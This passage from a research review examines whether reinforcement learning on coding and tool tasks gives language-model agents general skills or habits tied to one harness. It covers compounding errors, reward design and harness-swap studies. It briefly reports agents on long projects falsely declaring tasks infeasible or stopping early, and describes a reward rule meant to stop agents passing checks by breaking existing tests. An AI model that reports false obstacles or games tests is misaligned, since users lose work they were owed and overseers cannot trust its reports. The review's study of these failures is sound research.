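Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and a single uncorrected error ruins the attempt. The agent then succeeds in 0.99^100, or 37%, of its attempts. Any of three improvements would raise this to about 61%:

- Better steps: each step succeeds with probability 0.995, and 0.995^100 is 61%.
- Recovery: the agent still gets 1% of steps wrong but repairs half of its errors, so only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage.
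- Better planning: the agent finds a way to do the task in 50 steps, and 0.99^50 is also about 61%.

Recovery and planning are part of transferable agency, but better steps may only mean that the agent knows more about something specific, such as Python. Any of the three can produce the same score, so we can't tell from the score which one training improved.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around. For an agent with step accuracy p, they work out the task length H at which its success rate is s:

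H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can handle, so a barely visible improvement in each step can cause a large jump in scores on long tasks.

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy on individual turns also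 fell as the task went on. The lengthening text caused part of this decline, and the models' own errors caused more of it. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the history, the models made more mistakes on later turns. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it.

### Reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen also worked on the office-task experiment in the previous section, where much of the gain may have come from a stronger model's trajectories. Their coding experiment rules out that explanation because it used only RL. It started from Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time.

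The agent trained on 1,000 tasks that required a specific change to a real code repository and 700 that required producing something in a command-line environment. Experts wrote all the tasks, with detailed requirements the agent could read and hidden tests of the requested behavior. The agent went through the tasks about once, with eight attempts at each.

For repository tasks, the reward was:

R = share of the new checks passed, if all the old tests still pass; otherwise R = 0

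Suppose a request comes with 12 checks for the new behavior, and the repository has 100 tests for what already works. An attempt that passes 3 of the 12 checks and breaks nothing gets a reward of 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of the old tests gets 0. The terminal tasks had no old tests, so the reward was the share of checks passed.

Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. If an agent fully solves a task in 10% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts will all fail or all pass 43% of the time, so pass-or-fail training has no difference between them to learn from. At a 5% success rate, this happens 66% of the time. With partial credit, the algorithm can still favor the better failed attempts, and the rule about old tests stops the agent from passing new checks by breaking existing features.

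### Six results

Mehta and colleagues tested the agent on six outside benchmarks. DeepSWE, unrelated to the agent of that name in an earlier section, consists of tasks that involve adding new features to existing repositories. Terminal-Bench 3 has harder and longer command-line tasks than version 2.1, and Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of version 3.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 large projects, such as writing a C compiler or building a working copy of Slack. Desai, Hu and colleagues estimate that the projects would take experts 40 to 400 hours, and they give agents between 2 and 10 hours. An average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, including text the model reread at later steps. None of the 13 combinations of agent and model tested solved more than 30%. Agents often failed because they checked their work poorly, declared the task infeasible or stopped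 too early.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | p-value | Implied fall in fatal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | +4.7 | 0.059 | 15% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | +12.4 | 0.055 | 29% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | +14.6 | 0.028 | 50% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | +10.7 | 0.010 | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | +7.6 | 0.029 | – |
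| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | +20.0 | 0.089 | 54% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if training had no effect. Only the three Terminal-Bench gains have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Combining the five independent sets of tasks, with Terminal-Bench 4 standing in for both recent versions, gives a p-value below 0.001. Combining only the three sets that came out after Surge AI collected its training data gives 0.004. The agent almost certainly improved at coding tasks in general. The evidence about multi-hour projects is much weaker, since the 95% confidence interval for the SWE-Marathon gain runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 42.

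The last column estimates the average number of fatal errors per attempt, which is −ln(success rate) if such errors strike at random and all tasks in a benchmark are equally hard. This number falls from 3.0 to 1.4 on SWE-Marathon and from 0.39 to 0.20 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Errors roughly halve on both benchmarks, even though top agents finish most tasks in the original Terminal-Bench within an hour. The SWE-Marathon result therefore doesn't require any skill that only matters on long projects. The model is crude because tasks within a benchmark vary a lot in difficulty, but it shows why the largest gain in points need not come from the largest improvement.

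For DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, the scores from before training are public results, not the researchers' own. When the researchers ran the original model on DeepSWE themselves, it scored 26.5%, which would make the gain there larger (p = 0.008). But that run also shows that scores from two setups can differ by 4.5 points, and a difference of that size in the other direction would remove almost a third of the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Without these two benchmarks, the combined p-value is 0.02.

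Mehta and colleagues report no score on held-out tasks from the training collection, so there is no transfer ratio to compare with those from the earlier experiments. They also did not train another copy of the agent on longer tasks, which would have shown whether it lost anything by practicing on shorter ones.

### Unfinished features

Most of the original model's failed attempts on DeepSWE came close to succeeding. Across the 83 failures, the median attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of them broke no existing behavior. Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model had solved. They found four recurring faults and linked each to something in the training tasks.

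| Fault before training | Behavior after training | What training rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a requirement | Carries every requirement through to the end | Separate credit for each requirement |
| Tests only the cases its own code handles | Tests the cases in the specification | Success on hidden tests |
| Breaks something that already worked | Lists what must stay the same before editing | No reward after any breakage |
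| Checks its work against an untested assumption | Builds an independent check | Correct work without a reference solution |

In one example, the original and trained models both attempted a task involving FastAPI, a framework for building web services. One of the task's 20 requirements was a component with two methods, one to read its statistics and one to reset them. The original model built nearly the whole feature with a sound design, but it wrote the two methods as functions outside the component. It passed 121 of 137 tests, and the other 16 failed because the methods were missing from the component. The trained model put them in the component, as specified, and passed all 137.

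The agent had to meet all 20 requirements to pass. An agent that meets each requirement 95% of the time meets all 20 in 36% of attempts. At 97.5%, it does so in 60%. Keeping track of a whole list is a useful general habit, but this pair shows more careful work on individual requirements and no sign of better long-range planning.

A SWE-Marathon project gives better evidence for planning. The agent had to write a program that decompresses Zstandard files, with no existing program to compare against. After training, it wrote a compressor first so it could make its own test files and check that the decompressor recovered the originals. None of the training tasks involved compressors.

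Mehta and colleagues conclude that the agent learned "a way of finishing work" and that it already had most of the relevant knowledge. The results fit this description, but the way of finishing may depend on the kind of task. In both the training tasks and the benchmarks, the agent gets a written specification and is graded by tests it can't see. An agent might learn to satisfy every line of a specification and still do badly when a client has only a vague idea of what they want. All six benchmarks involve coding or command-line work, so the results can't rule this out.

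The examples also come only from tasks that the trained model newly solved, as in the office experiment. The figures on near misses avoid this problem because they cover all of the original model's failures on DeepSWE, but the researchers give no matching figures for the trained model. Those figures would show whether its remaining failures contain fewer dropped requirements or just different ones. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells this kind of task, though the team chose the final version of the model in advance and did not tune the training on any benchmark.

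The trained agent also took fewer steps. Its median attempt fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. The DeepSWE reduction is 35%, and the researchers' before-and-after scores imply 37% fewer fatal errors on that benchmark, so shorter attempts could explain nearly all of the gain even if each step was no more reliable than before. But the agent may also have taken fewer steps because it made fewer mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty.

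### Measuring the effect of length

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a long task is harder than its parts would predict. Researchers would divide the task into stages and have the agent attempt each one from a correct starting point. They would then multiply the stages' success rates to predict the success rate for the whole task, and compare that prediction with the actual rate.

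For example, if an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, it should complete all four in 0.8^4, or 41%, of attempts. If it does so in only 10%, something besides ordinary compounding is getting in the way. Peng and colleagues express the difference as a "horizon residual":

residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

The residual here is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or 1.41. A residual of zero would mean the stages fully predict the result. A negative residual would mean the agent does better than the stages predict, perhaps because it recovers from errors.

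The same comparison could show what RL improves. Suppose training raises success on each repair from 80% to 90%, and so raises predicted success on all four to 66%. If actual success rises from 10% to 16%, the residual is still 1.41, and better performance on the individual stages explains the whole gain. If actual success rises to 40%, the residual falls to about 0.5, and the agent must also have improved at something that matters only when the stages are combined. Mehta and colleagues did not measure stages separately. None of the nine earlier studies that Peng and colleagues compare, including SWE-Marathon, made the full comparison.

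Some of those studies come close. In ChainSWE, agents tried to fix a series of bugs in one repository. They fixed 58.9% when they started each bug from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix when starting from correct code. Some of those 318 would have happened anyway because agents' results vary between attempts, but the drop in the average suggests that earlier mistakes make later work harder. Mehta and colleagues' agent learned to protect existing behavior, a habit that should be especially valuable on long projects.

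In SWE-Marathon, none of the 71 attempts in which the agent condensed its history partway through succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the rest. Condensing may have removed information the agent needed, or it may have happened mostly in attempts that were already going badly. Peng and colleagues note that only an experiment could distinguish between these explanations.

### Lengthening a task on purpose

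Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measured a task's length as the smallest number of actions that could complete it. For instance, buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes fifty actions. This avoids a problem with the four-environment study's measure, "planning complexity", which counted the agent's own steps and so rose whenever the agent failed.

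Researchers made database and operating-system tasks longer by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, and made web and robot tasks longer by joining several together. They collected more than 3,100 attempts by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. As tasks got longer, success rates generally stayed steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came very early for web tasks and later for database and operating-system tasks.

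If errors compounded at a constant rate, the largest drop, in percentage points, would come when the task first got longer, and later drops would be smaller. The sharp later drop instead suggests that errors became more frequent as tasks grew. However, Wang and colleagues did not test the added steps on their own, so those steps may have been harder than the original ones.

A judge model sorted the failures into seven types. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and forgotten instructions dominate on long tasks, and that using larger models alone is unlikely to fix them. The judge's labels agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 40 failures, but as Peng and colleagues point out, they describe what went wrong without showing why. An agent that forgets an instruction may have a poor memory, or it may have filled its history with the results of an earlier mistake.

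### Training on shorter and longer tasks

If long tasks teach agency because they are long, lengthening them without changing anything else should help. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, using tasks that had the same rules and reasoning and differed only in the number of actions they required. Longer tasks made RL severely unstable. The agent had more chances to go wrong, and it was harder to determine which of its decisions had led to success.

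Pass-or-fail training can quickly run out of successes as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, all eight attempts at a 200-step task fail about 32% of the time. At 400 steps, all eight fail about 87% of the time.

Kim and colleagues shortened the tasks by letting the agent combine several actions into one or by dividing the goal into subgoals. Training became more stable, and results improved on Sudoku, Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained this way also did better on longer versions of the tasks. Length by itself seems to hinder training more than it helps. But the longer versions followed the same rules, so a habit tied to those rules would have carried over as well as a general one.

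Longer tasks can help when the model is ready for them. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (*h1*, 2025) linked simple school mathematics problems into chains and used RL on progressively longer ones. Accuracy on harder mathematics benchmarks rose by a factor of up to 2.06. They also show in theory that increasing the length gradually can require exponentially fewer examples than starting with the longest chains. However, the model answered these problems by reasoning, without an environment that could respond to its mistakes.

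An agent also needs enough tokens or steps to finish its task. *LexiHorizon* (2026) compared RL for web research with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens per attempt, keeping all other settings the same. Under the lower limit, many attempts ran out of tokens, and the agent learned to write and search less. It gave fewer valid answers and had lower benchmark scores. The WebGym agent, whose tasks took only about 12 steps on average, instead improved when its developers lowered its step limits. A tight limit may discourage aimless work if most tasks fit within it, but otherwise it may discourage necessary work.

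Long trajectories might also be useful because their later parts contain more errors and repairs. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) studied this by using imitation learning to train copies of Qwen3-8B on the same command-line trajectories, cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. Successful attempts on Terminal-Bench rose from 78 at 4,000 tokens to 97 at 8,000 and 111 at 12,000, but were 110 at 16,000.

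Between the shortest and longest cutoffs, the number of successes that involved recovering from an error rose from 61 to 83, but their share of all successes fell from 78% to 75%. Longer examples made the agent more successful overall, with no sign of a particular improvement in recovery. They also gave the model more text to learn from, so length was not the only difference.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of training on short tasks failing to carry over to long ones. At each step, an agent saw all the data tables it had produced so far and chose between two commands. After supervised fine-tuning on four-step tasks, a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed all 20 four-step test tasks, 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of 20 sixteen-step tasks.

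Nie and colleagues hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next command. Without further training, the same model completed all 20 eight-step tasks and 18 of the 20 sixteen-step tasks. They also tested its later choices one at a time, starting from a correct state. On the sixteen-step tasks, it chose correctly 50.4% of the time when it could see everything, which is no better than chance, and 98.3% of the time when the other tables were hidden.

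The main problem was therefore that the model had learned to choose well only when little was visible, not that its errors compounded. This habit was specific to the training environment, and a test on four-step tasks would have missed it. Hiding the other tables also gave the model a hint about which ones mattered, so clutter may not explain the whole difference. Even without this training, a 27-billion-parameter model completed 16 of the 20 longest tasks with everything visible. Kimi K2.7 Code is much larger still, which may be one reason its gains from ordinary coding tasks seem to have carried over to projects that last for hours.

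## The same work with different tools

Nie and colleagues hid some of an agent's data tables without changing its task. Researchers can go further and swap the whole harness, so that the agent fixes the same bugs in the same repositories through different tools. This swap is the cleanest test for an environment-specific prior, because the subject, difficulty and background knowledge stay the same. If the gain from training disappears, the agent must have depended on something in the old harness. The Stanford students' BabyAI experiment also changed only the interface, but their agents had learned too little for the result to show much.

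### One edit in two harnesses

Suppose an agent has found the line of code that makes dates come out a month late. It trained with an editing tool like the one in SWE-Agent, an open-source harness, and now has only a shell.

| | Harness used in training | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `str_replace_editor` | `bash` |
| Arguments | File path, old text, new text | One command |
| The edit | `dates.py`, `m = month + 1`, `m = month` | `sed -i 's/m = month + 1/m = month/' dates.py` |
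| If the old text is on two lines | The tool refuses the edit | The command changes both lines and prints nothing |
| If the history gets too long | The harness condenses it and the attempt continues | The attempt ends |

The new name and arguments are mostly superficial changes, which an agent can handle by reading the tool descriptions. The new editor's failure to refuse ambiguous edits is more dangerous. In training, the editor rejected every such edit, so the agent never had to check whether the text was unique. In the new harness, skipping that check can break a second line without warning. The control loop matters too, because reading whole files was harmless in training but can now end the attempt.

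A lower score in the new harness doesn't prove that a model depends on the old one, because the new harness may be worse for every model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, which is made by the model's developer, Anthropic. The gap could arise because training fitted the model to Claude Code or because Claude Code would help any model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that each of three harnesses had characteristic failures that two unrelated models shared, so some failures come with the harness regardless of training. A proper test needs the model's scores in both harnesses, before and after training.

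### Losses after a swap

DeepSWE-Preview, the agent that earlier sections called DeepSWE (not the benchmark of the same name), scored 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified in its developers' setup but 36.4% in the simple loop that Cao and colleagues used.

That is weak evidence of dependence on the original harness. Cao and colleagues warn that the setups may not be strictly comparable, and a loss of 5.8 points is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs of one agent. Most of the gain from training also seems to have carried over to the simple loop, where DeepSWE-Preview still scored 12 points higher than the untrained Qwen3-32B (24.4%). If the untrained model would have scored the same in the original harness, about two thirds of the gain carried over.

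Models trained in a fixed pipeline had more trouble. Agentless, the best-known pipeline for fixing software, uses separate prompts to have the model identify the faulty file, then write an edit, and then write a test. The model never picks a tool or decides when to stop. Cao and colleagues tried two models trained this way, Kimi-Dev and SWE-Swiss, in their open loop. Both struggled to follow the tool-calling instructions and scored so far below their published results that the researchers left the new scores out of their comparison.

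The largest reported loss is 29 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), citing *DCAS* (Thangarajah, 2026), reports that models fine-tuned on one harness's trajectories lost up to that much in another harness, while base models varied far less. This is the section's best evidence for an environment-specific prior, because the base models provide a control that the DeepSWE-Preview scores lack. But the fine-tuned models learned by imitation, and RL may create less dependence on the harness or a different kind.

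The problem could be widespread among open models, since Thangarajah notes that nearly all open trajectory datasets come from a single harness, OpenHands. But training in one harness doesn't always cause it. In the same study, a model fine-tuned on a small set of single-harness trajectories that included planning improved consistently in other harnesses.

*CoTrace* (2026) describes a similar dependence in an agent for command-line tasks. Its researchers improved the harness and the model in turn, starting from Qwen3.5-9B. The trained models did better in the harness that had generated their data and worse in mismatched ones. There, more attempts broke down early or ended without a patch, so the models may still have known how to fix the bugs but been unable to operate the tools.

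### Kimi-Dev and the cost of adapting

A model that fails in a new harness may need only a little practice there. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kimi-Dev* that pipeline training teaches a model skills, such as finding and repairing faulty code, and that a model with these skills can become an agent with a small amount of further training.

They started with Qwen2.5-72B and trained it in three stages:

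- Further pretraining on about 150 billion tokens, drawn largely from GitHub issues and code changes.
- SFT on reasoning that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had produced while working through the pipeline's questions.
- RL on the editing step, with a reward of 1 if the patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise.

In the pipeline, the finished model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, choosing among 40 patches using 40 tests it had written. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of four versions of the model, the original and the one saved after each stage, on up to 5,016 trajectories of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working in SWE-Agent. They tested every copy in SWE-Agent too.

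Without any of these trajectories, the pre-RL version did better than the RL version. Yang and colleagues suggest that RL might have overfitted the model to the pipeline's format. But with only 100 trajectories (about 8 million tokens), the RL version matched the best single-attempt score the original model reached with all 5,016 (about 400 million tokens). With the full set, the RL version scored 48.6%.

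So the same training made the model worse at first but quicker to adapt. The initial drop supports an environment-specific prior, and is what matters to a user who plugs a model into unfamiliar software. The quick adaptation suggests that the format habit was hiding skills that carry over, which is closer to the hypothesis of transferable agency. This result matters more to a developer, who can train the model on another hundred trajectories.

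RL explains only part of the quick adaptation. After 200 trajectories, the version with only the further pretraining had already caught up with the two later versions. More than half of that pretraining data, counting repetitions, was synthetic and contained patterns of reasoning and of agents interacting with tools. Kimi-Dev had therefore been trained on agent-style work before it was adapted to SWE-Agent, so it is not a pure example of a pipeline model becoming an agent.

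Most of what carried over was also skill at repairing code. Yang and colleagues ran each adapted model three times on the 500 tasks and checked whether its first complete fix was already correct. The original model's first fix was correct in 484 of 1,500 attempts, and later revision added 94 successes. The RL version's first fix was correct in 605 attempts, and revision added 113. Better first fixes account for 121 of the RL version's 140 extra successes, and better revision accounts for the other 19. The RL version did make better use of long attempts, as it kept solving more tasks beyond 70 turns, while the original model leveled off at around 50.

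A bug in the mathematics library SymPy shows how revision can help. In 40 attempts through the pipeline, Kimi-Dev never found the right file. In SWE-Agent, all four adapted versions wrote a script that showed that their first fix had failed. Only the RL version then listed every parent class of the faulty object and found the one that caused the problem. This is a single example, but the pipeline could not have rewarded this reaction directly, because it never let the model see the result of a fix and try again.

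### Current models in several harnesses

In the best-controlled harness comparison of 2026, Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses. Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, while the third, mini-SWE-agent, has only a shell. Liu and Han also reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed, to measure how much results vary by chance.

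On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as a rerun. Switching to a different model changed 26%. Agents also edited about the same files after a swap as after a rerun. Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out moderate differences for any one model, so four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks. Results on those tasks ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses.

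Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in other harnesses as in Claude Code, where it should do best if training had tied models to their developers' harnesses. It solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier tasks it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not significant. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also found that models gained little from their own developers' harnesses on long AI research tasks. Kimi-K2.7-Code averaged 0.055 higher in its developer's harness than in Claude Code, but it also averaged 0.046 higher than in Claude Code when it used OpenCode, which is not specific to any model.

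Some pairings of model and harness did go badly. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. In 34 attempts, the model's response hit a length limit and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt it to continue. All but one of those attempts failed. This is a harness effect, but it is only weak evidence about habits learned in training.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 52,168 trajectories on six benchmarks, reports much larger differences. The table shows average success rates, in percent, over four attempts at each of 45 SWE-bench tasks.

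| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 32.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 11.7 |

Only OpenCode appears in both studies, so the other harnesses may suit some of these models badly. The software that connects a harness to a benchmark can also change scores a great deal. Liu and Han cite an earlier comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

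Kimi K2.7 also had the kind of tool-calling problem one would expect from a narrow prior. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days, it scored 70.4 in OpenCode and 11.9 in Pi CLI. In 40.5% of the Pi attempts, the model at some point wrote in its reasoning that it would take an action but never issued the call. However, those attempts scored almost as well as the other Pi attempts, so something else must explain most of the gap.

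Neither study compares models before and after training, and developers seldom disclose which harnesses they trained in. A model that had practiced in all three of Liu and Han's harnesses would pass their test even if it could not handle a fourth. Models seem to keep some preferences from training. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that no set of tools was best for every model, and recommends harnesses that meet each model family "where its training left it".

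### Varying the tools during training

The simplest remedy is to rename the tools between attempts. A function might be called `get_order` with an argument `order_id` in one attempt, and `q7` with an argument `ref` in the next. The description still explains what the function does, so an agent that reads it succeeds both times, while one that relies on a memorized name fails when the name changes.

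The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes RL in simulations of more than 150 kinds of service, with tool and parameter names randomized. It does not isolate the effect of randomizing the names. The model scored within 2 points of the similarly sized Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on three tool-use benchmarks and was ahead on two of them. Even if renaming works, it leaves error messages and the control loop unchanged, so it would not have helped with the ambiguous edit above.

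The Chinese developer MiniMax concluded that varying the tools in training was not enough to make its M2 model work well in different harnesses. According to MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025), M2 began training with a Python interpreter, a search engine and a browser. Adding more tools raised benchmark scores, but performance "would plummet" in a different harness. MiniMax then varied the system prompt, the user's request, the files and services in the environment, and the tools' responses. It says M2 went on to exceed expectations in obscure harnesses that its developers had barely considered. Running a model in unfamiliar harnesses is the right kind of test, but MiniMax gives no scores.

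M2 reasons between actions and still depends heavily on its harness to keep its earlier reasoning in context. MiniMax attributes many users' complaints to software that deleted this reasoning. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) describes a later RL system that can train a model in arbitrary harnesses. Yet MiniMax's M3 model scored twice as high in OpenCode as in Codex CLI in the table above. We don't know which harnesses M3 trained in, so we can't say whether varied training failed or whether M3 would have done even worse without it.

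Zhang and colleagues recommend training on the same tasks in several harnesses, but they did not try it. The closest experiment, in *CoTrace*, was discouraging. In one version, the researchers pooled 149 to 308 successful trajectories per round from several candidate harnesses, and none of the resulting models was good enough to replace its predecessor. When they used only 30 to 50 trajectories per round that matched the current harness, model training added 6 solved tasks out of 102. But they tested each model only in the current harness when deciding whether to keep it, so they would also have rejected a model that had improved only in unfamiliar harnesses.

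## DeepSeek-V3.2: training on two domains or on many invented ones

MiniMax found that its M2 model needed more than new tools to cope with unfamiliar harnesses. A developer can go further by having a model invent thousands of environments, each with its own data, tools, tasks and grader. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this for V3.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that RL on invented tasks alone raised scores on three tool-use benchmarks, while a model whose agent training covered only search and coding did not improve on them.

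### How DeepSeek made the tasks

DeepSeek gave an agent a category, such as trip planning, and a sandbox with a shell and a search tool. The agent then worked in four steps:

- It found or generated data, such as lists of hotels and restaurants, and stored it in a database.
- It wrote tools for the database, such as a function that returns all the hotels in a city.
- It proposed a simple task and wrote two programs, one to solve the task and one to check the answer. The solving program could use only the tools, never the database itself. If its answer failed the check, the agent revised the programs until it passed.
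- It made the task harder in several rounds, updating both programs and adding tools when the existing ones were no longer enough.

In one finished task, the agent must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two meals must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the afternoon's ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser if the hotel is cheaper. Finding a valid plan takes a lot of searching, but a program can easily check one.

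DeepSeek kept only the invented tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. This filter removes impossible tasks, but not tasks whose checker accepts wrong answers. The tasks were still hard. On a sample of 50, GPT-5 solved 62% in one attempt and DeepSeek's own V3.2-Exp solved 12%. The finished V3.2 also trained on about 81,000 search, software and code-interpreter tasks, so the invented ones made up only about 5% of its agent tasks.

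### What the comparison shows

To isolate the effect of the invented tasks, DeepSeek started from V3.2 after SFT and applied RL on those tasks alone, in a mode without lengthy reasoning. Scores rose substantially on τ²-Bench and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, two benchmarks that connect agents to services such as GitHub, databases and browsers. DeepSeek compared the results with V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model whose agent training covered only search and coding. It plots the results as curves without a table of scores, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio. The finished V3.2 scored 77.2% on τ²-Bench, 38.6% on MCP-Universe and 26.5% on MCP-Mark in the same mode.

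A skeptic of transfer can cite V3.2-Exp, which practiced long, demanding search and coding tasks but did not get better at using other tools. Some benefit seemed likely on MCP-Universe, which includes web searching and managing code repositories. SA-SWE-32B's small gains outside software repair also fit the skeptic's view. Someone who expects transfer can cite the other model, which practiced in made-up environments and improved with tools it had never used in RL.

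The comparison provides weaker evidence for the skeptic's side, because the two models differ in more than their environments. V3.2-Exp had its own post-training, which combined agent tasks with RL on reasoning and human preferences. A fair test would train two copies of the same checkpoint for the same number of steps, one on search and coding and the other on invented tasks.

The evidence for a gain from invented tasks is stronger, because DeepSeek measured it from the checkpoint where that training began. But that checkpoint had been trained on supervised data from specialist models, including one for general agent tasks, so RL may have improved skills the model had already learned by imitation.

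The invented tasks also resemble the benchmarks in form, since in both the agent calls named functions to read or change structured data. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, show how much form can matter. They trained Qwen3-8B with RL on 15,096 invented tool tasks, using another model to simulate the tools and the user. In the main version, they removed key details from the instructions, so the agent had to ask the user for them.

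| RL training data | τ²-Bench, mean of three domains (%) | BFCL-V4, multi-turn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 28.1 |
| Math and search problems only | 28.8 | 37.9 |
| With invented tasks, all details given | 28.7 | 39.1 |
| With invented tasks, some details hidden | 43.3 | 42.6 |

In τ²-Bench's customer-service jobs, the invented tasks helped only when they included practice at questioning a user. Asking for missing information is useful in many real jobs, but the tasks apparently taught little else that helped on the benchmark. DeepSeek's trip-planning task states every requirement at the start. If DeepSeek's other tasks do too, practice at asking questions can't explain its own gain on τ²-Bench.

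The finished V3.2 often kept rechecking its work until it ran out of context, especially on MCP-Mark's GitHub and browser tasks. An agent can evidently carry a general habit into new environments and overuse it there.

### From invented tools to search and code

DeepSeek did not report whether its invented tasks improved search or coding. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (April 2026) trained agents in 1,978 synthetic environments with 19,822 tools, then tested them on search and coding. They based the environments on real tool servers, tool documentation and product plans, and had a research agent collect matching data from the web. They kept a tool if it passed more than half of its tests, and a task if a test agent succeeded in at least two of five attempts. The tasks took more than 20 turns on average.

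The trained version of Qwen3-8B beat the original on all seven search and coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and two versions of Terminal-Bench. Dong and colleagues conclude that it learned strategies that transfer. As in the office-task experiment, though, much of the improvement may come from imitating a teacher model. Before RL on 5,000 tasks, the model imitated 40,000 trajectories from a version of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, and the researchers give no scores from between the two stages.

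Their MCP-Mark results also show where the gains were concentrated. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Service | Qwen3-8B | After training | Qwen3-14B | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postgres database | 4.8 | 19.1 | 9.5 | 38.1 |
| Files | 3.3 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 16.6 |
| GitHub | 0.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Notion | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Browser | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Databases and files account for about 75% of the smaller model's total gain and 85% of the larger one's. The training environments consisted of databases and files, so we would expect this result if training mostly helped with familiar kinds of material.

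*DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that broad tool training can improve software repair. The team trained Qwen3-8B with 373 real tools for search, code execution, finance, biology, medicine and academic research, but not on software repair. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10.8% to 13.2% after SFT and to 18.3% after RL. A copy they trained on software tasks scored 19.5%, so broad training achieved 86% of the gain from software training. Most of the improvement came during RL, so the teacher is a less likely explanation for it than in *Agent-World*.

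The software specialist may have been weak, and practice at running code probably helped the broadly trained agent. Still, narrow training can make a model worse at other tasks. On a benchmark of medical records, the original model scored 38.4%, the software specialist 14.2% and a web-search specialist 17.8%, while the broadly trained agent scored 57.3%.

### Two thousand tasks on synthetic tool servers

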